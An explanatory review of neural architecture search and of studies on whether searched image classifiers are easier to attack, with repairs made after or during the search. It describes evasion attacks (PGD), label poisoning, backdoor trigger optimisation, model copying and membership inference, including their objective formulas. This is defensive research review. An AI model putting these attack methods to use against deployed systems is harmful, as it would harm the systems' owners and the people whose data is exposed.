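# Repairing automatically designed machine learning models after the search or changing the search itself

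## What is an automatically designed model, and where can a weakness in it be repaired?

An automatically designed model is a machine learning system whose structure a program chose. The program produces many candidate designs, scores them and keeps the best one. Researchers have applied the idea mainly to neural networks, where it is called neural architecture search (NAS). A neural network passes its input through a series of simple mathematical operations, many of which contain adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, but the operations and the connections between them must be chosen first. For a long time human experts made these choices, and NAS gives the job to an algorithm. In *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2023) date the first attempts to the late 1980s and the surge of interest to a 2017 paper by Zoph and Le. They count over 1,000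 papers on the subject since 2020.

More recently, developers have begun to run the same kind of search over the harness of an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools). *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines the harness as everything in the agent except the model, including its loop, tools, context and safety controls. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), for example, the language model stays fixed while a coding agent writes successive versions of the harness and can consult the code, scores and logs of every earlier version.

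An automated search keeps the design with the best score, which usually measures accuracy on ordinary data, so the chosen design can still be easy to attack. Pang, Xi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, found that image classifiers designed this way tend to be more vulnerable than ones people designed. They distinguished two options for developers, which are to repair the finished model or to change the search so that it selects a different one. The weaknesses each option can fix depend on the order of steps in the search.

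### From search space to deployment

DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search) is a good example because so much later work builds on it. Liu, Simonyan and Yang introduced the method in *DARTS* (2018), and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes essentially the same procedure.

Every search starts from a search space, the set of all designs the program may choose. DARTS searches for a cell, which is a small pattern of operations, rather than for a whole network. It builds the network by stacking copies of that cell. Inside a cell, each node holds an intermediate version of the image, and each connection between nodes applies one operation to it. Liu and colleagues allowed eight operations: four kinds of convolution (a small filter that slides across the image), two kinds of pooling (which summarises small patches), a skip connection, which passes its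 input on unchanged, and a "zero" operation, which means no connection.

Even this small kit yields an enormous space. A cell has two input nodes and four intermediate nodes, and in the finished cell each intermediate node takes input from exactly two earlier ones. The *k*-th intermediate node has *k* + 1 earlier nodes to draw on, hence *k*(*k* + 1)/2 possible pairs, with seven non-zero operations available on each of the two connections. Multiplying over the four nodes gives

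$$\prod_{k=1}^{4}\frac{k(k+1)}{2}\times 7^2 \approx 10^9$$

possible cells. DARTS looks for two cells at once, a normal one and a "reduction" cell that shrinks the image, so the space holds about 10<sup>18</sup> designs.

The older search method treats the problem as a black box. It proposes a design, trains it, scores it, and uses the score to propose a better one. This works, but it took a great deal of computation. Liu and colleagues cite 2,000 GPU days (one GPU day is one graphics processor running for one day) for a leading search by reinforcement learning and 3,150 for one by evolution, compared with four for their own search.

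Most of the saving comes from how the program scores candidates. Training one full-size DARTS network takes a day and a half on a single GPU, so fully training even a thousand candidates would occupy that GPU for four years. Searches therefore estimate how well each candidate would perform. Many modern methods train a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate as a part. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains that the candidates share weights, so one training run serves them all. White and colleagues warn that the textbook division between searching and scoring does not hold for these methods, which include DARTS, because they do both in the same computation.

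### How DARTS makes its choice

During the search, DARTS does not commit to one operation per connection. It gives each candidate operation *o* a trainable number α<sub>o</sub> and lets the connection compute a blend of all the candidates:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

The fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. All the α's start at zero, so every candidate starts with an equal share. Because the shares can change smoothly, the program can adjust them by gradient descent, the same method that trains the weights. It works out which small change would lower the loss (a measure of how wrong the answers are), then moves a little in that direction.

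That leaves two sets of numbers to fit, the architecture weights α and the ordinary model weights *w* inside the operations. DARTS fits them on different data:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \mathcal{L}_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}\mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

In the formula, *w*\*(α) is the set of model weights with the lowest loss on the training data for a given blend α. The outer problem is to find the α whose fitted weights perform best on validation data, which was not used to fit them. Liu and colleagues held out half of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, as validation data.

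Fitting α and *w* on separate data matters a good deal. DARTS with this split produced a network with a test error of 2.76%. Fitting them in turn on all the data gave 4.16%, which is worse than the 3.29% from sampling 24 random designs and keeping the best. The DARTS paper's guess is that without separate data the architecture weights α overfit, meaning that they adapt to quirks of the training images.

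Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the network to completion after every small change in α. DARTS takes a shortcut and replaces *w*\*(α) with the result of one training step from the current weights:

$$w^*(\alpha)\approx w-\xi\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

where ξ is the size of the step. The program then alternates, one update of α on validation data and one update of *w* on training data, until the search ends. Liu and colleagues knew of no proof that this converges, though in practice it settled with a suitable ξ. The price of the shortcut is that the program judges designs by weights that are nowhere near fully trained.

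Suppose the candidates for a single connection are a convolution, a pooling operation and a skip connection, and the search ends with α values of 1.0, 0.0 and 1.2 (invented numbers). Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.00 and 3.32, which add up to 7.04. The shares are therefore 39% for the convolution, 14% for the pooling and 47% for the skip connection. In the final choice, the skip connection is kept because it has the largest share, and the other two are removed.

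The winning operation had less than half of the total weight, so the finished connection can give a different output from the blended connection used during the search. If the three operations would output 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for some input, the blended connection passes on 1.15, but the finished connection passes on 0.5. The network scored during the search is therefore different from the one the search produces, and Liu and colleagues name this mismatch as a possible weakness of their method.

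The skip connection can still be removed, because each node keeps only its two strongest incoming operations, from two different earlier nodes. If the strongest operations on two other connections into the same node have shares of 55% and 50%, our skip connection, at 47%, disappears too. The ranking ignores the zero operation, so a connection can end up in the finished cell even if "no connection" had the largest share on it.

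The result of a search can depend on its random starting point, so Liu and colleagues ran theirs four times, trained each resulting cell briefly from scratch and kept the one with the best validation result. They then discarded all the weights learned during the search. The search had used a network of 8 cells, trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data). For the final model, they stacked 20 cells, set the weights to random values, trained for 600 epochs and only then measured accuracy on the test set. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes training the selected design from scratch as the last step of supernet methods in general. The trained model is then deployed to classify unlabelled inputs.

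A DARTS search therefore passes only a wiring diagram to the deployed model, and a change to the search can affect that model only by changing the wiring. If a developer hardened the supernet against attack, for example, the hardened weights would be discarded with the rest.

### Five ways to attack the result

Whether a model is weak depends on what the attacker can access or change. Pang and colleagues tested five kinds of attack. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), has published a vocabulary that covers the same kinds but names some of them differently.

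In an evasion attack the attacker controls only the input, at the time of use. They take an image *x* that the model classifies correctly and add a small alteration δ that changes the answer. If the attacker wants a particular wrong class *t*, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta\in B_\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)$$

where *f* is the model, ℓ the loss and *B*<sub>ε</sub> the set of alterations small enough to count. With a limit of 4/255, a value Pang and colleagues used, no colour value in the image may move by more than 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD): take a small step in the direction that the gradient favours, pull the result back inside the limit if it has strayed, and repeat. PGD needs full knowledge of the model, which the field calls white-box access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers and has to estimate the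 gradient from many queries.

Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker who controls some of the training examples or their labels tries to make the model learn the wrong thing. Pang and colleagues used a crude form of this attack, randomly relabelling up to 40% of the images, and measured the resulting loss of accuracy. They call this "model poisoning", which can be confusing because NIST reserves that term for attacks in which the attacker directly controls the model's parameters.

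A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data: the attacker plants the trigger in training and later presents it to the deployed model. They can also get in through the source code, particularly when a company outsources its training. Pang and colleagues gave their attacker more power still. It starts from a clean model and adjusts the weights θ and the trigger *r* together, so as to minimise

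$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+r),t\big)$$

averaged over the training data, and the victim then uses the altered model. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean inputs, so that nobody notices; the second sends inputs with the trigger to the attacker's class; λ sets the balance. A good backdoor therefore needs two measurements, how often the trigger works and how much ordinary accuracy it costs.

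An attacker who can only send queries to a model can still copy it by training a replica on the answers. The replica needs to behave like the original, which is easier to achieve than recovering the original's weights or architecture. The main constraint is how many queries the attacker can send.

Membership inference also works through queries. The attacker has an example and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on a hospital's patient records, confirming that a person's record was included breaches their privacy. The attack relies on models tending to do better on examples they were trained on. The attacker can look for unusually high confidence or, if the model reports only a label, estimate how far the example is from the point where the label would change.

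### Two places for a repair

Pang and colleagues posted their paper in 2021, and the USENIX Security Symposium published it in August 2022. In both versions, they use "post-NAS" mitigation to mean applying existing defences to a model that the search has already produced, and "in-NAS" mitigation to mean building robustness into the search itself. Plainer terms for these are post-search and in-search remedies.

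A post-search remedy works on the model that the search selected. The most familiar one keeps the wiring and retrains the weights in a different way. Adversarial training, the example Pang and colleagues chose, generates attacked inputs throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. A developer can also edit the wiring by hand, for instance by replacing a skip connection with a convolution. The new convolution has no trained weights, so the model must then be retrained. Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and add an outer layer that changes its inputs or outputs. A very simple outer layer withholds confidence scores, which prevents the easier form of membership inference. Randomized smoothing is more elaborate. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. NIST counts it among the few defences against evasion that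 have held up.

For in-search remedies, the general statement of NAS by White and colleagues serves as a map. It has the same two levels as the DARTS formula, with a design *a* from a search space *A* in place of the blend α:

$$\min_{a\in A}\; \mathcal{L}_{val}\big(w^*(a),a\big)$$

A developer can change the space *A*. If it excludes skip connections, the search cannot select a design that contains one. They can change the objective by adding the loss under attack to the validation loss, so that the search penalizes fragile designs. They can keep the objective and change the scoring, which is how the program estimates *w*\*(*a*) and ranks the candidates. Both in-search changes that Pang and colleagues propose for DARTS alter the scoring. One takes five training steps instead of one before judging a design, and the other multiplies the weight of every skip connection by a number between 0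 and 1. Finally, they can change the data on which the search computes its losses, for example by removing suspect examples. Some changes to the data resemble changes to the objective. For example, mixing attacked images into the validation set may have much the same effect as adding a term to the objective.

Pang and colleagues classify the rewiring of an existing model as in-NAS mitigation, alongside changes to the search, presumably because both target the same structural features. It seems more useful to classify repairs by whether the search has to run again. Replacing an operation in a finished cell by hand doesn't require a new search, so it is a post-search remedy, as are any such replacements among the edited DARTS cells that Pang and colleagues tested.

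In-search and post-search remedies require different amounts of computation. For DARTS on CIFAR-10, the four searches took 4 GPU days, selecting the best cell took 1 and the final training took 1.5. An in-search remedy repeats all 6.5 GPU days, and takes longer if the new scoring is slower. A post-search remedy repeats at most the final 1.5, although adversarial training multiplies that figure because it generates new attacks throughout training. The gap is much larger for a search that took 2,000 GPU days, and few developers would rerun one to fix a single weakness.

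Some developers have no search to change because they reuse a published cell. Liu and colleagues used the cell they found on CIFAR-10 for ImageNet, a far larger image collection, without a new search; the training alone took 12 days on one GPU. Developers who reuse a cell this way inherit any weaknesses in its wiring, and unless they are willing to run their own search, they can only use post-search remedies.

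## Are models found by search easier to attack, and why?

Pang and colleagues compared networks found by ten search methods with seven designed by people. The search methods included DARTS and several of its descendants, an evolutionary method called AmoebaNet, and a baseline called Random, which samples designs from the search space. The hand-designed networks included VGG, an older stack of convolutions, and ResNet and DenseNet, which rely heavily on skip connections.

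Every network was trained from scratch for 600 epochs with the same settings and no adversarial training, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet32 (pictures from 60 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels). The searched models were on average at least as accurate as the hand-designed ones, so poor accuracy cannot explain any weakness to attack. On ImageNet32, they averaged 74.9%, against 69.6% for the hand-designed models.

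### What the attacks achieved

To test evasion, Pang and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 test images from each dataset, limiting perturbations to 8/255. Each attack aimed at a particular wrong class. The easiest target was the class the model ranked second for that image, and the hardest was the class it ranked last. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the searched models over 90% of the time for the easiest target and over 75% for the hardest. It succeeded less often against the hand-designed models on all three datasets.

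These were short attacks, with at most three steps for the easiest target and seven for the hardest. Longer attacks would probably have succeeded more often against every model, so the percentages reflect how quickly an attack succeeds more than whether a model can withstand one at all.

Pang and colleagues also counted how many models they could successfully attack using each image, this time with a limit of 4/255 and the hardest target. Attacks succeeded on seven searched models for over 300 images, but on seven hand-designed models for fewer than ten. They infer that the searched models have similar weaknesses, perhaps with a common cause.

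I̶t̶ is easy to read too much into this.

 The count covered nine searched models but only seven hand-designed ones, so "seven" means seven out of nine in one case and every single model in the other. High success rates could also produce both numbers without any shared weakness. Suppose the attack beat each searched model 78% of the time, independently of the rest (an invented rate). The chance that a given image works against exactly seven of the nine is

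$$\binom{9}{7}(0.78)^7(0.22)^2\approx 0.31$$

or about 310 images in 1,000. If the rate for the hand-designed models were 50%, about 8 images in 1,000 would work against all seven. The counts are good evidence that the searched models were easier to attack at this limit, but weak evidence that they fail in the same places.

The gap also appeared in a black-box attack, which estimates the gradient by adding small random changes *u* to the image, scaled by σ, and comparing the answers on either side:

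$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n/2}\big(f(x+\sigma u_j)-f(x-\sigma u_j)\big)\,u_j$$

With *n* = 400 queries per step on CIFAR-10, the searched models were again generally weaker, especially for the hardest target.

In the poisoning test, randomly relabelling part of the training data hurt the searched models more than the hand-designed ones. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels changed, they lost about 4 percentage points more accuracy, and the gap widened as the share of wrong labels rose. According to the listed settings, the models were trained for 50 epochs in this test instead of 600. The shorter training may matter because a model that learns slowly may not have had time to memorise the wrong labels.

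On CIFAR-10, the TrojanNN backdoor attack worked almost 100% of the time on most searched models and lowered their ordinary accuracy by less than 3 points. It also worked very well on the hand-designed models, so the two groups differed by only a few points in success rate, and also in how much accuracy they lost. When the attacker optimised the trigger against four neurons (single units inside the network) instead of one, the success rates moved closer together, but the difference in lost accuracy tended to grow.

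To test copying, Pang and colleagues trained replicas on the victim models' outputs and measured the cross-entropy between the replicas' predictions and the victims'. Lower cross-entropy means a closer copy. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results after 8,000 queries. ENAS is another search method that shares weights between candidates.

| Victim | ResNet replica | DenseNet replica | DARTS replica | ENAS replica |
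|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (hand-designed) | 1.286 | 1.509 | 1.377 | 1.455 |
| DenseNet (hand-designed) | 1.288 | 1.245 | 1.231 | 1.381 |
| DARTS (searched) | 1.272 | 1.115 | 1.172 | 1.125 |
| ENAS (searched) | 1.259 | 1.050 | 1.115 | 1.151 |

Both victim models found by search are easier to copy than either hand-designed one, whichever replica the attacker uses, but the difference is tiny with a ResNet replica.

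For membership inference, the attacker saw only labels. Pang and colleagues scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training image above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, the attack's AUC was close to 0.5 against the hand-designed models and averaged over 0.05 higher against the searched models. Later work disputes this result more directly than any other.

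### Why a search might favour weak models

Pang and colleagues trace all five results to the way a search scores its candidates. The search scores them long before they are fully trained, so it tends to select designs that learn quickly, even if slower designs would match them after 600 epochs.

They expect a fast learner to have two properties. One is a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient changes little when the weights change a little. Formally, there is a constant *L* such that

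$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')\|\le L\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

for any two settings θ and θ′ of the weights, and a smaller *L* means a smoother loss. The other property is low gradient variance. Training estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, and if the estimates barely differ from batch to batch, each step goes in nearly the right direction. The variance is

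$$\mathrm{Var}(g)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|g-\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2\big]$$

where *g* is the gradient from one batch.

Both properties could help an attacker as well as a developer. If the loss is smooth around the image, the gradient direction that PGD follows is still useful at the end of the step, and a black-box attacker needs fewer queries to estimate the gradient. The model should also be easier to copy, since a replica needs fewer examples to match a simple surface. The label-only membership attack uses estimated gradients to move along the boundary between two classes, so it should also work better when that boundary is smooth.

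For poisoning, Pang and colleagues use a convergence bound from Ghadimi and Lan. It limits the expected excess loss, which is how far the model remains from the best fit to its training data. If all *T* training steps have the same size α, the limit is

$$\frac{D^2}{T\alpha(2-L\alpha)}+\frac{\sigma^2\alpha}{2-L\alpha}$$

Here *D* is the distance from the starting weights to the optimum θ\*, σ² is an upper bound on the gradient variance, and the final weights come from a randomly chosen step. The first term vanishes as training continues, leaving a limit of σ²α/(2 − *L*α). With α = 0.1, lowering *L* from 10 to 1 reduces this limit from 0.1σ² to about 0.053σ². The limit is also proportional to σ², so it falls a hundredfold if σ² does.

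A model with a smooth loss and steady gradients should fit its training data more closely. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, it also fits the wrong labels more closely, which lowers its accuracy on clean test images. Pang and colleagues treat a backdoor as a combination of evasion and poisoning, but omit the detailed analysis for lack of space.

### How well the explanation holds up

The measurements partly support this account. Before training, the searched models' gradient variance was more than 100 times lower than that of the hand-designed models. It then grew during training, while the hand-designed models' variance hardly changed. This fits the idea that searches pick models that train quickly. But an evasion attack targets the trained model, and the difference has shrunk by the end of training.

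The evidence on smoothness is more limited. *L* is hard to measure directly, so Pang and colleagues plotted how the loss changes as the weights move in two random directions. The two searched models, DARTS and ENAS, have flatter surfaces in these plots than ResNet and DenseNet. Plots around individual input images show the same pattern.

They also state a theorem that smoothness in the weights implies smoothness in the input, but the published proof doesn't work. It assumes that the gradient changes slowly, then treats this as a limit on the gradient's size. It also relies on the false claim that if the squares of the *n* numbers in a row of weights add up to 1, the absolute values of the numbers add up to at most 1/√*n*. The row (1/√2, −1/√2) is a counterexample, since its absolute values add up to about 1.41 and the supposed limit is about 0.71. Without a valid proof, only the plots support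 the claim about inputs.

The convergence bound also has a gap. It is stated for any smooth loss, but it can fail when the loss has several flat points, as a neural network's loss generally does. If training starts at a flat point that is worse than θ\*, the gradient is zero and, without noise, the weights never move, yet the bound still shrinks towards zero. The bound needs a further condition, such as a bowl-shaped loss. Networks that learn quickly may still learn wrong labels quickly too, but the theorem does not prove this for networks whose loss has several flat points.

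More basically, smoothness alone does not make a model easier to evade. The attacker also needs a slope to follow, and a loss that is completely flat around an image is as smooth as possible but has no slope. Some researchers therefore treat a smooth loss around the input as a protection and deliberately search for models that have it.

### Shallow cells and skip connections

Pang and colleagues looked for the same preference for fast learners in how cells are wired. They define the depth of a cell as the number of connections on the longest path from an input node to the output. Its width is the combined width of the intermediate nodes connected to the inputs, where each node has width *c*. Shu, Wang and Cai had earlier found that wide, shallow cells train faster than narrow, deep ones with the same number of nodes and connections.

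| Search method | Cell depth | Cell width | Skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet | 4 | 3*c* | 2 |
| DARTS | 3 | 3*c* | 3 |
| DrNAS | 4 | 2*c* | 1 |
| ENAS | 2 | 5*c* | 2 |
| NASNet | 2 | 5*c* | 1 |
| PC-DARTS | 2 | 4*c* | 1 |
| PDARTS | 4 | 2*c* | 2 |
| SGAS | 3 | 2*c* | 1 |
| SNAS | 2 | 4*c* | 4 |

The average depth is a little under 3 and the average width about 3.3*c*. (The paper gives the DARTS cell a depth of 3 in this list but 2 in a later passage.) Five of the nine cells contain more than one skip connection. Skip connections were introduced to help gradients travel back through deep networks, which also helps an attacker who follows the gradient. Skip connections also tend to gain large weights during a DARTS-style search, which makes the search more likely to keep them.

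I am not convinced that these features explain the gap.

The cells range from two to four connections deep and have one to four skip connections, yet Pang and colleagues report that the searched models were similarly vulnerable, especially on CIFAR-10. If depth and skip connections were the main cause, the results should vary more. The list also has no figures for the hand-designed networks. DenseNet, which links all its layers through skip connections, was still among the models that resisted attacks better.

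### How far the claim extends

The gap between searched and hand-designed models depends on how much the attacker may alter the image. Pang and colleagues repeated the evasion test on CIFAR-10 with limits from 3/255 to 12/255, counting any wrong answer as a success. The hand-designed models did better at every limit, but their advantage shrank as the limit grew, and the success rate against both groups approached 100%. Ordinary training does not make a network resistant to PGD, whether a person or a search designed it. Replacing a searched model with a ResNet therefore helps slightly when the attacker is limited to small changes, but hardly at all when larger ones are allowed.

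The evidence for why searched models are easier to attack is correlational. These models learn fast and have flatter loss surfaces, but they also use the same small set of operations and the same template of stacked cells, whereas Pang and colleagues picked the hand-designed networks for their variety. Any of these shared features could be responsible.

The best evidence against that alternative is the Random baseline, whose designs come from the same search space but without the preference for fast learners. It differed from the other searched models in the backdoor and membership tests, and Pang and colleagues take this as a sign that the selection matters, not just the space. The inference is reasonable but rests on a single baseline. A firmer test would change the depth or the skip connections of one cell and hold everything else fixed, which their edits to the DARTS cell partly do.

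All ten methods search for cells. Pang and colleagues did not test searches that choose a whole network layer by layer, which they list as a limitation. They also leave open whether robustness, accuracy and efficient search conflict or whether one method could achieve all three.

*On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) at least partly supports the evasion result. It also compares searched and hand-designed networks without adversarial training, and reports that the hand-designed ResNets and DenseNets are more robust on large datasets, on complex tasks and against stronger attacks such as PGD. This claim is narrower than that of Pang and colleagues, who found a gap even on CIFAR-10.

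The pattern may not hold when the search has a different goal. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) describes a search that aims for both accuracy and robustness, followed by adversarial training. The resulting design transferred well to other tasks, which the paper presents as a break with the "traditional prejudice" that searched networks fall behind as tasks get harder. The earlier measurements covered searches that optimized only for accuracy and models with ordinary training, so they don't conflict with this result.

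### A privacy study with the opposite result

Studies directly disagree about membership inference. In *On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared ten searched designs with ten hand-designed ones, including all seven that Pang and colleagues had used, and found that the searched models usually leak less about their training data.

They tested the label-only attack and four stronger ones. In all four, the attacker sees the model's confidence scores, and in two, its weights and gradients as well. The attacker trains a second classifier to tell members of the training set from non-members. The examples for that classifier can come from a shadow model, which the attacker trains on their own data to imitate the target, or from part of the real training set that the attacker already knows.

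When the attacker had a shadow model but no access to the weights, nine of the ten searched models on CIFAR-10 were more robust than every hand-designed one. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the strongest attack reached an AUC of 0.7068 against the most vulnerable searched model and 0.7121 against the least vulnerable hand-designed one. Among the exceptions, a DARTS model appeared more vulnerable than VGG on STL10, a set of object photographs.

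Both teams cite the finding by Shu, Wang and Cai that searches favour wide, shallow cells that learn quickly, but they expected opposite results. Pang and colleagues reason that fast learning makes a model easier to attack. Huang and colleagues reason that such cells usually generalise well, so the model treats training images and new images alike and reveals little about which is which.

Huang and colleagues blame the disagreement on the choice of images in the earlier test. Pang and colleagues describe a random sample from the training and test sets, but Huang and colleagues report that the released code picks images on which the model is highly confident. A rough calculation supports this explanation. The hand-designed models classified about 79% of unseen CIFAR-100 images correctly. If they also classified almost all their training images correctly, as seems likely after 600 epochs, an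 attacker who guessed that every correctly classified image was a member of the training set would get an AUC of about 0.6 on a random sample. The reported scores near 0.5 are easier to explain if the sample left out most of the images the models misclassified.

The later study also has a weakness. Huang and colleagues split each dataset into four equal parts, so each CIFAR-10 model trained on only 15,000 images, and they stopped training after 100 epochs. Accuracy on new images ranged from 54% to 81%, far below the 95% to 97% in the earlier experiment.

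Some of the searched models had also not fully learned their training images. Accuracy on those images, calculated by adding the reported gap to the test accuracy, was practically 100% for the hand-designed models. The ENAS model got 63.4% on test images and only 2.7 points more, or about 66%, on its training images. The two DARTS models, GDAS and SETN reached between 73% and 80% on theirs. A model that has not learned its training images can leak little about them, so these five comparisons are weak evidence of how much the same designs would leak after full training.

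The other five searched models learned their training images almost perfectly. Their gaps of 19 to 24 points were close to VGG's 22 and smaller than those of most hand-designed models. At least four of the five must be among the nine that beat every hand-designed model, so unfinished training cannot fully explain the result. Huang and colleagues ran their DARTS and ENAS searches in a smaller search space with five operations, so despite the shared names, the resulting cells are not the ones that Pang and colleagues attacked.

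The evidence that searched models leak more is weak. There is somewhat better evidence that they leak less, but it comes from lightly trained models. Neither study shows what happens when both groups are fully trained and the attacker's images are a fair sample.

Huang and colleagues also examined which cells leak by running their strongest attack on the 2,678 most accurate designs from a public collection of trained designs in the DARTS search space. The AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88, so a developer can't infer much about how much a model leaks from the fact that a search produced it. They advise evaluating each model individually.

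The leakiest cells had more convolutions, particularly ones connected directly to the cell's inputs. In the reduction cells, average pooling was far more common among the designs that leaked least. Huang and colleagues used a trained predictor to turn these differences into wiring patterns, then applied the patterns to ten sampled designs and retrained them. The predictor was poor (its correlation with the true ranking was only 0.38), but changing up to four connections in the reduction cell lowered the average AUC from 0.814 to 0.786, and test accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.6%. The improvement is modest, but it is stronger evidence than a correlation across different models because Huang and colleagues changed the wiring and measured again.

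Huang and colleagues found that deeper networks leaked less and wider ones leaked more, which agrees with Pang and colleagues about shape. The two groups differ on operations. Pang and colleagues suspect skip connections and suggest replacing them with convolutions, while Huang and colleagues advise developers to limit convolutions, especially those next to the inputs. A developer who replaces skip connections with convolutions to resist evasion should therefore measure privacy again.

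## How far does retraining repair a searched model?

A developer can retrain a searched model's weights instead of changing its wiring. The usual defense against evasion is adversarial training, which Pang and colleagues tried on both searched and hand-designed models. They found that its effectiveness depends on the model's design, so the search still affects how well retraining works.

### One step of adversarial training

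Ordinary training looks for the weights *w* with the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest loss after an attacker has done their worst to every image:

$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta_i\in B_\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is one of the *N* training images, *y*<sub>i</sub> is its correct class and δ<sub>i</sub> is an alteration within the limit ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's.

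Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a network of any useful size, so the developer runs PGD for a few steps and settles for what it finds. Each step changes the image by the rule

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_w(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here sgn keeps only the direction (up or down) of the gradient for each colour value, α is the step size, and Π<sub>ε</sub> enforces the limit. The step has a plus sign because this attacker wants any wrong answer, so it raises the loss on the correct class.

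*Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses common settings, with a limit of 8/255, seven PGD steps of 2/255, and batches of 256 images. In each training step, the program holds the weights fixed and attacks all 256 images. Suppose one colour value starts at 100, and the gradient points up for five steps, down for one and up again. The value climbs to 102, 104, 106 and 108, stays at 108 because of the limit, drops to 106 and ends at 108. The program then trains on the altered images with their original labels, adjusting the weights slightly to lower the loss. Because this changes the model, the program has to compute new attacks for the next batch.

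Retraining with PGD is slow. Each of the seven PGD steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update, so training takes eight times as many passes as ordinary training. For the DARTS network on CIFAR-10, 600 epochs would take about 12 GPU days instead of 1.5, nearly twice as long as the original search, selection and training combined. Repairing a model after the search therefore doesn't always save computation, although developers can reduce the time by training for fewer epochs.

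A developer can also mix the two kinds of training by weighting the loss on clean images by 1 − β and the loss on attacked images by β. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives the min-max problem above. Values in between trade some robustness for accuracy on clean images.

### Uneven results on searched models

Pang and colleagues adversarially trained their models on CIFAR-10, then measured how much ordinary accuracy each had lost and how often PGD attacks still succeeded. A few of the searched models, including DARTS, were close to the hand-designed ones on both measures, but others, including DrNAS, did worse on both. They suggest that differences in wiring are responsible, such as how densely the nodes connect, the number of convolutions and the size of the cells. They conclude that adversarial training may not repair every searched model.

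This result fits poorly with their explanation that searched models are weak because of shallow cells and skip connections. The DrNAS cell is deeper than the DARTS cell and has one skip connection rather than three, so by those criteria DrNAS should have been more robust. A developer could not have predicted the result from ordinary accuracy either, since before adversarial training DARTS scored 97.0% and DrNAS 96.9%.

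This evidence still comes from only one dataset and one attack, and the few designs compared differ in many ways at once. *NERO-Net* (2026) also points out that studies of robust architectures often rely on adversarial training, which makes it hard to tell how much of the robustness comes from the architecture. One way to address this is to give many designs exactly the same adversarial training and measure how much their robustness differs.

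### The same training for 6,466 designs

Wu and colleagues did this for an entire search space and published the results as a benchmark called NAS-RobBench-201. *HERCULES* (2026) describes it as a common framework for evaluating future work on robust search.

The cells in this space are smaller than those of DARTS. Each has four nodes and six connections, and each connection applies one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or the zero operation. That gives 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 cells, of which 6,466 are distinct.

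Wu and colleagues trained every design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120 (pictures from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels), with three random starting points on each. The roughly 58,000 training runs of 50 epochs took about 107,000 GPU hours, or twelve years on a single GPU. One run takes under two hours, and the total is large because the study covered the whole space.

They then attacked every trained model with 20-step PGD and with FGSM, a cruder single-step attack, at limits of 3/255 and 8/255. At the larger limit they also ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which is black-box.

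The designs differed widely despite identical training. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues report accuracies of about 40% to 70% under FGSM. The upper figure matches the smaller limit, and the range must describe most of the designs, since at least one falls well below it. The worst designs are useless however they are trained. If all six connections carry the zero operation, the cell passes nothing on and the network can only guess, which is right 10% of the time with ten classes.

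The table compares the best design on CIFAR-10 with the designs that several search methods would have picked. The local and random searches looked up 150 designs per run, and their figures are averages over 100 runs. Local search moves repeatedly from a design to a better-scoring neighbour. AdvRush is derived from DARTS and is designed to find robust designs.

| How the design was chosen | Ordinary accuracy | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
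|---|---|---|---|
| Best average robust accuracy of all 6,466 | 79.4% | 69.2% | 48.2% |
| Local search, scored on ordinary accuracy | 79.6% | 69.2% | 47.8% |
| Local search, scored on PGD accuracy (8/255) | 79.4% | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Random search, scored on ordinary accuracy | 77.9% | 67.6% | 47.0% |
| AdvRush | 58.7% | 48.9% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | 33.2% | 28.5% | 21.3% |

The DARTS entry is a different cell from the one Pang and colleagues retrained. It comes from a different search space, and Wu and colleagues used a faster version of DARTS that evaluates a design with its current weights, without the single training step of the standard method. A developer therefore can't rely on the name of a search method to predict how well its designs will retrain.

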